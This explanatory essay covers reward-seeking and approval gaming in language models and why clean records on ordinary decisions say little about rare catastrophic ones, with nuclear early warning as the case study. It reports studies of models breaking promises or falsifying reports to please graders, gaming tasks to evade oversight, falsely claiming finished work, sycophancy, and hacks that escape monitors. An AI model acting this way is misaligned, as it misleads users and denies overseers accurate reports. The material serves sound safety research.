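Habits that pleased one set of raters may not please another, but a model that had learned to work out what its raters reward could adapt to new ones. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looked for this ability. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Training can select for approved behaviour without the model having such beliefs, but it can also produce them, because paying attention to the grader earns high scores in almost any training task.

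Nobody can detect reward-seeking by watching a model whose grader rewards the right thing, because honest work then looks the same as work done to please the grader. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but that they could finish only by using it.

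The models came from different stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave similar results. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the relative influence of users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

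These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that anyone uses. The growth was also weaker and less certain on some of the coding tasks. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning evidently can produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so.

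Other work suggests that the o3 result is not peculiar to one model. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed tasks more or less often depending on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability, and credit for partial success. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to game tasks where the harm was minor, and successful gaming on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of gaming that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the habit probably transferred more easily than it would between real jobs.

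Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes this behavior in daily work, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and produced long lists of what they had done. They were most likely to skip the trickier parts, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete, and they almost never expressed doubt about the quality of their work. Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and doubts that it reflects a plan. He attributes most of it to a mix of habits that were rewarded in training, and thinks the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

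Greenblatt also had other copies of the models review the work. These reviewers helped, but after reading the write-ups they often believed a task had gone better than it had, occasionally even when told exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This is one person's experience with unusually long and difficult tasks, and Greenblatt expects these problems to be much less common in ordinary programming under close supervision. But the pattern fits the calculation above, in which h rises as sound answers become harder to produce.

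### Advice that people prefer

In programming, tests sometimes expose a bad answer, but personal advice usually has no such tests, and the person asking is often the only judge. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* summarises two studies of sycophancy from early 2026. In the first part of a study in *Science*, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts in which the forum unanimously judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, usually in neutral-sounding language and without saying outright that the poster was right.

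The researchers then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, but they judged the sycophantic one to be of higher quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. A forum's verdict doesn't establish who was right in a quarrel, and a change of attitude measured straight after a conversation may fade. Still, a developer who trained on these people's ratings would have made the model more sycophantic, and the participants could not have explained to the developer why this happened.

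Checking each statement for accuracy doesn't fully solve this. Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT built a mathematical model of a chatbot that affirms whatever its user suspects, and of a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Even this rational user could spiral into near-certainty about something false. Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not prevent the spiral, because it could still select truths that favoured the user's hunch. Warning the user helped but did not fully prevent the spiral either.

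Even a rational person who knows about the bias can't simply allow for it. The researchers compare the situation to a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everybody. The prosecutor then arranges an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, half of them wrongly, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works. An adviser that selects its evidence to win approval can have the same effect on a user without stating anything false. The resulting errors do far more harm when the user is a commander in a crisis than when the user is quarrelling with a friend.

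### The approver at work

Experience with a good system makes approvers less careful. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some participants a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Participants with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than those working without it. Some also followed its wrong instructions even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

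Expertise only partly protects approvers from missing errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms together with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

One survey experiment put 113 people in a simulated nuclear alert similar to the one in 1983, when a Soviet officer had to judge whether a missile warning was real. They read five crisis scenarios involving the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators, and had one minute and 45 seconds per scenario to estimate the risk and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four scenarios, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked unthreatening,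 but an AI adviser put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Without an adviser, 8.8% of participants launched. Among those whose adviser had been reliable throughout, 31.4% did. Among those whose adviser had raised one plainly unreasonable alarm in an earlier scenario, only 9.1% did, about the same as with no adviser.

These are small groups, so the difference comes to fewer than a dozen people, and 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague. Still, four good experiences were enough to produce the effect, and one visible failure was enough to remove it. Training on approval specifically reduces visible failures. In the example of the thousand recommendations, the reviewer rejected 80 drafts before training and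 rejects none afterwards, so the reviewer loses the experiences that would have kept them alert while 60 flawed drafts go through.

Replacing the human approver with another language model may not help. The same experiment put two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the participants' place, with ten runs per condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the final scenario. With the reliable adviser, GPT-4 launched in four runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5 did not cite the adviser as a reason but said that the early-warning data looked dangerous, so anyone reading the explanation would have taken it for an independent judgement.

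### How small the hidden share can be

An optimist can accept all these mechanisms and still argue that h is small when developers do their work well. Better raters are the most direct way to lower it. Suppose raters with more time, better tools and access to the records catch 95 of the 100 flaws, and training hides only 5% of those. About 10 flawed recommendations then get through, down from 60 in the original example. That is a large improvement, but these raters let only 5 through before training, so the number has still roughly doubled unless training also removed some flaws they couldn't see.

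Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and Davis's character Simplicia relied on this limit when she called sycophancy a mild failure. In the calculation with three kinds of answer, tightening the limit by lowering β from 2 to 0.5 leaves about 60% of answers visibly flawed. Sound answers and answers that merely look sound rise to only about 20% each. Fewer flaws are then hidden, and the reviewer can still catch the visible ones. But the ratio of sound answers to those that merely look sound stays the same, so the tighter limit reduces both repairs and concealment.

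*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an experiment that limited how far training could move open models from their starting point. The models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning now described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Without the limit, they showed more misbehaviour of other kinds. Keeping a model close to its starting point may therefore make it safer overall but its remaining faults harder to see.

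Methods that change what training rewards or where its effects go are more promising. OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improves models across several measures of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core result on one open model, including on subjects the training had not covered, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, and that those models had less room to improve.

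Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. Their method instead steers what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This could also remove hacks the monitor missed, presumably because those hacks drew on the same parameters. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

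In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also found large differences in how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. An approver who doesn't know the answer can't tell when a confident guess is wrong, and the differences suggest that the frequency of such errors depends partly on how developers train their models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

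Greenblatt had given a 70% chance that the behaviour in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, no program can check the result, and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. Even measuring h is difficult on those tasks, because it takes a judge who can see flaws that the best available raters miss.

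## Why success on ordinary decisions says little about the rare catastrophic one

An organisation deciding whether to trust a model with a critical decision will probably look at its record on ordinary ones. Suppose a perfect judge, who catches the hidden flaws that real approvers miss, has checked every one of those ordinary decisions and found no serious error. Even that record supports only a modest claim about how often the model fails, which isn't enough when a single failure would be catastrophic.

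### Three million clean trials

If a system fails on each decision independently with probability p, the probability of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that would give such a run a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 decisions without a failure, the bound is therefore about 3 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million decisions without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

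Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because over 10,000 decisions it gives roughly a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe. An organisation that will accept only a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe over its 10,000 decisions needs a failure rate of one in 100 million, and showing that rate takes 300 million trials without a failure.

A system that has made 1,000 decisions without a failure may never fail, so the bound is not an estimate of its failure rate. But a system that fails on average once in 500 decisions would also produce such a record about 14% of the time, and nobody can tell from the record alone which kind of system produced it.

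Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If software just met this standard, testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, allows stronger claims, but that these can still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications need.

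Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs, and it seems to fit advisory systems well. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so keeping the chance of failure to one in a billion per flight requires an extremely low failure rate per input. A system that receives one input a month can meet the same standard with a much higher one. Testing it would take about 16 days at a tenth of a second per test. A model that advises on rare emergencies is much more like this system than like an autopilot.

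Somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right. A program can do this for arithmetic, but an expert who spent ten minutes on each of three million recommendations would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerned the software that runs the tests and the test oracle, meaning whatever decides if an answer is correct. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system allow far stronger evidence than a large air traffic network does.

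### Repairs restart the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. If a model makes two million good decisions and then a terrible one, and its developers retrain it, the new version may well be better, but it has no record yet. A developer who releases a new version every week, with a million decisions a week, never gets the upper bound on any single version's error rate below three in a million. Fast retraining lowers the latency in Christiano's low-stakes bound, but it also makes evidence of very high reliability harder to collect.

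Some of the evidence gathered before a small repair should still count, because the repair probably leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. Software engineers have tried to use such evidence in reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08% over six stages of repair. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the flight standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

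Early repairs are quick because they fix faults that appear often. OpenAI's rapid withdrawal of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was one such repair, since the fault appeared in conversations all over the world. The speed of that withdrawal gives little idea of how long developers would take to find a fault that appears only in one kind of emergency.

Letting several programs vote makes failures much rarer if the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, two or more would then fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption on 27 versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is at least as much reason to expect shared mistakes from language models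 trained on much the same text and on ratings from similar people.

### Cases that nobody can sample

The 3/n rule also holds only if the test cases are drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose one decision in two million is a crisis, and the model fails in every crisis. Its overall failure rate is then one in two million, which meets a standard of one in a million, and it would have about a 22% chance of completing three million representative trials without a failure. If crises stay that rare, the low overall rate is reassuring. But an organisation that bought the model for use in crises may need it every day in a tense month, and it would fail each time.

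An unprecedented crisis has no earlier cases to sample. Testers can use other historical emergencies, but there are few of them, and a language model has probably read how the famous ones ended. Testers can also write new scenarios, but these contain only the surprises their writers could imagine. In a real emergency, the inputs may also change because sensors fail, officials send contradictory reports, or an opponent feeds in false ones.

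Generating more cases by computer adds less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. Suppose testers turn 1,000 scenarios into three million by changing names, dates and readings. If the model gets either every variation of a scenario right or every one wrong, the effective number of trials is close to 1,000. The bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and it applies only to scenarios like the original 1,000.

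### Rehearsing the catastrophe

An optimist can answer that developers don't have to wait for real disasters, because they can test a model on invented crises. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators for the same reason, since real ones are too rare and too dangerous to learn from. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a crisis. If the model handles 300 representative crises without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in a crisis is 1%, so crises add at most one failure per million decisions overall. Establishing that bound from ordinary trials would take three million of them. A 1% chance of disaster each time would still be far too high for a model used only in crises, but developers can also train the model on every failure they find in rehearsal.

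Christiano worked out this approach in a 2016 essay on learning with catastrophes. The approach relies on an oracle, a person or process that reads a transcript of what a system observed and did, then determines whether the system acted catastrophically. The transcript can be hypothetical, so training can begin before the system has done anything real. During real use, the system has no time to ask the oracle. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, so that people could reasonably expect it to handle them.

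If developers could consult the oracle without limit, they could run the system in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they found a catastrophe, they would train the system on it with a reward of −1 and start the search again. This process must eventually finish if the learner is competent and some policy exists that never acts catastrophically. But the number of possible environments is exponentially large, so nobody can search them all.

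Christiano therefore replaced the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second system that chooses the environment and earns a reward when the first one acts catastrophically. In this form of adversarial training, the two play up to N games before each real episode, and the first system goes ahead only if the adversary wins none of them. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to that result, because the adversary doesn't choose environments at random. The result is reassuring only if the adversary's environments are at least as likely to cause a failure as real ones. Christiano saw serious problems with the method and didn't expect it to work by itself.

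### Stories without injuries

Christiano also proposed the experiment that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues carried out at Redwood Research and described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model generated a sentence to follow three sentences of a story, and a second model, a classifier, had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a "catastrophic" failure, a harmless stand-in for a real catastrophe.

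The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it would accept. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the failures found so far.

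This made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In small samples, the worst text that the original classifier accepted described the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst that the final one accepted only implied that a character's father had died.

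Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary text. The researchers collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of those, and the later ones missed two or three. Anyone who saw only this large, representative test would have thought the original classifier as safe as the final one, and would have had little reason to suspect that a contractor could fool either in under half an hour.

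Part of the reliability came from being able to reject text freely, which most crises don't allow. The researchers set the classifier to reject anything slightly suspicious, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could propose another sentence. An operator who needs advice within two minutes can't keep discarding it until something passes, and having no advice may itself be dangerous.

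The classifier was tiny by present standards, with 304 million parameters, and the team failed to train a language model to attack it. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so developers can now automate much of the contractors' work. Even with a stronger attacker, the experiment would still depend on its most important assumption, that the people overseeing training can recognise a catastrophe in any example. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them.

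### The judge of a rehearsal

Someone has to judge how well the model did in a rehearsed crisis, and if they judge by how good the advice looks, approval gaming is a problem in rehearsal too. A judge who misses failures at random has only a limited effect on the statistics. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean rehearsals rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. But if developers train the model until this judge finds nothing wrong, the only failures left are ones this judge can't see. The judge catches none of these, so no number of clean rehearsals can put a bound on their rate.

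The adversary has the same weakness. It is rewarded when the judge calls the result catastrophic, so it learns to look for disasters the judge recognises. Ziegler and colleagues saw that the findings depended heavily on who was searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, while the researchers, using the same tool but different strategies, found much more blatant ones.

Rehearsal has one large advantage over ordinary rating because whoever writes a scenario can decide the facts beforehand. If the sensor is broken in the script and no attack is under way, a judge can mark a confident warning of attack as wrong, however persuasive it sounds. The judge can also take a week over a decision that the model made in seconds. When a crisis depends on a hidden fact like this, scripted scenarios could remove much of the incentive to please.

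Rehearsals help less when the right decision depends on how people would react. Suppose a model advises a government to make a public threat. In the rehearsal, the opponent backs down or retaliates according to somebody's guess about the opponent, and a model trained on thousands of such games becomes good at choosing actions that succeed under that guess. The designers can also choose the facts of the scenario, but that doesn't settle whether the decision was sensible. If the evidence strongly suggested an attack, a warning may have been right even though the script called for a false alarm.

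A reader of Christiano's essay raised a technical version of this point. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and the environment can do anything, then some environment produces a disaster whatever the system does, so no system could pass. The oracle must therefore judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the system knew, and a well-written justification can sway that judgement. Christiano foresaw some of this and concluded that for powerful systems the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI more competent than the system being trained. No such team yet exists for decisions on which the best human experts disagree.

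### From small matters to large ones

Developers may still not need to test every crisis if a model's character carries over from ordinary decisions to crises. People often reason this way about each other. Someone who has repaid small loans for years seems safer to trust with a large one. Similarly, a model that admits uncertainty about a recipe might also admit it about a radar track. Another reader of Christiano's essay similarly argued that even a fairly weak AI would know enough to avoid catastrophes if it accepted human correction.

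Success on ordinary decisions is evidence about performance in a crisis only to the extent that the two have common causes. If models that would fail in a crisis also make two small errors per 1,000 ordinary decisions, while sound models make one, then over 10,000 decisions the unsound models would make about 20 errors and the sound ones about 10. That difference would help distinguish them. But if both kinds make ordinary errors at the same rate, even a million ordinary decisions would not change the odds that a model is sound.

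Training on some traits can improve behavior beyond the cases it covers. In an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on traits such as truthfulness, using realistic situations from health, science and education. The gains spread to other subjects and persisted under adversarial pressure. In a partial replication by Samyani and Jozdien, an open model also became more robust to such pressure after only 100 training steps. But a new subject is a smaller change than a new level of stakes. Bad habits can also spread, and models that had learned to game low-harm tasks began gaming tasks with serious harm.

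Training can also strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For traits that people can read off the answers themselves, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability, and ΔT is the change in the trait's average level. Suppose 20% of answers follow the user's suggestion. If a training step multiplies their probability by 1.08 and that of all other answers by 0.98, the share rises to 21.6%. The covariance is 0.016, exactly the size of the increase.

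Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation that rewarded only quality. A trait that tended to occur in good answers became more common, although the reward ignored it. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers, and measured how much wrong suggestions swayed its answers. The equation closely matched the changes they observed.

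A model whose users are experienced engineers can learn to defer to their hunches even if a perfect judge rewards only accuracy. The hunches are usually right, so answers that follow them usually score well. The model's record on ordinary decisions would be excellent, and its deference would do harm mainly when the engineers faced something new and their first judgment was wrong.

Ordinary training also has little direct effect on rare behaviour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a common reinforcement learning method pushes a behaviour in proportion to how often it appears multiplied by its average advantage in reward. At equal advantage, a behaviour that appears in one answer in ten gets 100,000 times the push of one that appears in one answer in a million. Training will therefore change what a model does in a crisis mostly by changing habits that the model also shows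 in everyday tasks.

More varied training should weed out narrow tricks that work in one setting and fail in others, leaving strategies that succeed almost everywhere. Honesty might be one of these, but so is working out what the grader wants. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. This is still a hypothesis, and vigji found no growth in reward-seeking in Olmo 3. Measurements with Apollo Research's framework may show when variety favours honesty and when it favours reward-seeking.

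A reward-seeking model behaves like an honest one wherever graders reward honesty, so a long record of ordinary decisions may not reveal the reward-seeking. Rehearsed crises could reveal it if the honest answer differs from the one a grader would like. But a reward-seeking model that recognises the rehearsal as a test of honesty would give the honest answer there too. A model that has been through thousands of invented emergencies may also mistake a real one for another exercise.

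## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

No country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack, so the people who run warning systems have learned from exercises, test launches and false alarms. So far they have recognised every false alarm before anybody launched a weapon in response. People are now starting to use language models in the work around these systems, where an officer or a president may have only minutes to judge a report.

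### From the sensor to the order

Missiles launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. Satellites would detect the heat of their engines within about a minute. Officers at the warning centres would then have a few minutes to check the signal and state how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they couldn't dismiss it, they would call senior commanders into a telephone conference, and the president would join if the threat still looked real. Ground radars could confirm the attack only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, many minutes into the flight. Most published estimates give the president less than ten minutes to decide, once the time needed for the briefing and for transmitting an order is subtracted. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten or fifteen minutes, which would leave hardly any time to decide.

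The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A president willing to rely on submarines, which can survive a first strike, can wait. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have minutes in one crisis and days or weeks in another. In either case, the US president can order a launch alone. No law requires a second official to agree. The officers who carry out the order check that it is authentic but don't judge whether it is wise, and no one can recall a missile after launch.

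### Sensor software and language models

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track launches, while people interpret the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Researchers have proposed software that compares a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or looks for patterns typical of a broken sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss.

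A classifier of this kind learns from recorded objects, each labelled with what it really was. The labels don't depend on whether anyone finds the output convincing, so the classifier can't improve its score by pleasing a judge. It may still fail badly, for instance when a real attack looks unlike any test launch. Approval could enter indirectly if developers used operators' verdicts as labels, because the classifier would then learn to repeat the operators' mistakes. Apart from that case, the argument about approval gaming applies only to the language models that summarise reports, write briefings and recommend actions, since their developers train them on people's preferences.

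It is unclear how widely such models are already used in nuclear command, control and communications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists that February, treats AI as already present in parts of these systems. Five months earlier, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. The two accounts probably differ partly over what counts as direct. The roundtable listed uses ranging from maintenance and message routing to advice for the president, and its participants saw little danger in some of these but extreme risk in decision support.

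Shanahan worries more about models used outside the formal system. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary intelligence networks feed into them. An analyst may use a language model for a routine report that later influences a nuclear assessment, and its readers may never learn that a model was used.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. It came from a test scenario that had somehow got into the live warning computers. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's main and reserve command posts. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat. Fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's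 airborne command post took off without him. Meanwhile, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites and established in about six minutes that none had detected a launch.

Early on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. Duty officers phoned NORAD, where nobody saw any sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's displays showed launches from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. But the displays did not match, the number of missiles kept changing without any pattern, and the sensors still showed nothing, so officers dismissed the alarm within minutes.

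Finding the fault took days. Engineers kept the system running in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur, and on 6 June it produced another false alarm. They traced both alarms to a failed chip, worth less than a dollar, in equipment that sent constant test messages to the command posts. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

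Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, but any missiles would still have been beyond the range of ground radar. Within minutes he reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't fully trust the new system, though he admitted he had been far from certain. About a quarter of an hour after the first warning, radar had still detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the glare of rocket engines.

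### The same alarms with a more persuasive report

None of these errors involved a language model, so we can only infer how one would have changed them. But each time, people relied on a clue that a fluent summary could easily have hidden.

In 1980, the missile counts on the warning displays made no sense, which was evidence of a fault. A model asked to turn the displays into a readable briefing might have written that between 2 and 220 missiles were approaching and that the count was still uncertain. Raters tend to prefer a coherent account like this, but it would have obscured the evidence of a fault. In 1983, Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. A model that had learned to give reasons for its conclusions could have explained the small number as a limited strike against Soviet leaders, making the oddest feature of the warning seem consistent with a real attack.

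The attack displayed in 1979 was a test scenario and already looked realistic. The officers were protected from error because they could check with the sensor sites directly instead of relying on the display. A persuasive summary would have made no difference to officers who checked, but it might have made some of them less inclined to do so. It could also have counted four command posts showing the same attack as four independent sources, although all four received it from NORAD's computers.

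Mistaking a second display fed by the same computer for independent confirmation could make an almost certainly false alarm seem as likely as not to be a real attack. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack, and real attacks come once in a thousand years. Any given warning is then about a thousand times as likely to be false as true. If an independent radar would confirm every real attack but only one false alarm in a thousand, its confirmation would make the odds roughly even. The second display adds no evidence, so the odds should stay at about a thousand to one against an attack.

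A well-designed model could also have helped. It might have recognised the test scenario, or said in its first sentence that the radars had detected nothing. Agahi notes that spotting faulty sensors would be especially useful because technical failures caused several past alarms. Whether a model does this depends on whether its training rewarded finding the fault or writing a briefing that readers liked.

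### A report about a ship

The closest real case so far involved conventional forces. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), CNN revealed that a false report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write this up in the standard format of a military intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to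 board, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

The account rests on four unnamed sources, and CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. Nothing in the account connects the error to training on approval, and a model can misread a manifest for many other reasons. The second use of AI is more relevant here because it gave a bad guess the familiar format of a conventional intelligence product, and readers across the military acted on it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, observes that all this happened under direct human supervision. As in 1979, the people who stopped it had checked the original evidence, though officials have more time to do that with a ship than with a missile.

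### Stopping, noticing and repairing the error

Whether people can still stop the harm depends on how far the response has gone. The fighters that took off in 1979 could land again, and bomber crews can shut down their engines. Sending up fighters or starting bomber engines still carries some risk, because an opponent who sees it may mistake it for preparation to attack. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. The stakes of one decision, ρ, therefore change by the minute. A mistaken sentence in a Monday briefing may do little harm if Tuesday's briefing corrects it, but the same sentence could lead to the destruction of whole cities if the president reads it with six minutes left to decide. Because Christiano's limit has to hold at the worst moment, nuclear warning is a high-stakes setting even though most days are uneventful.

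The chance that somebody notices an error in time depends on what the error is about. Radar will contradict a false report that missiles are in the air, at the latest when none arrive. But no sensor can refute a claim that an opponent's exercise is cover for an attack, because that is a claim about intentions. Agahi warns that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that AI systems may lack. Language models are most useful for this kind of interpretation, where approvers have the least to check it against.

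A mistaken launch would do irreparable harm. It would kill people in numbers that no compensation could address, and it would probably bring retaliation. In 1980, the engineers could wait three days for their fault to recur because other people had caught the first false alarm.

### Why one bad assessment is rarely enough

A false assessment can cause a launch only if warning officers believe it, no other sensor contradicts it in time, and a president decides against waiting. An optimist can point to a long record of these barriers holding. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD had 151 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation, and only four of them raised the alert level of US forces. An article in War on the Rocks notes that people caught such errors during the Cold War. The barriers also work without any retraining, so they protect against the first error as well as the second.

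By the 3/n rule, 151 alarms without a mistaken launch are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2% per alarm. The true rate was surely far lower, because most of those alarms came nowhere near a launch decision, but that argument relies on how the barriers to launch work rather than on the count, and it assumes that the barriers fail independently.

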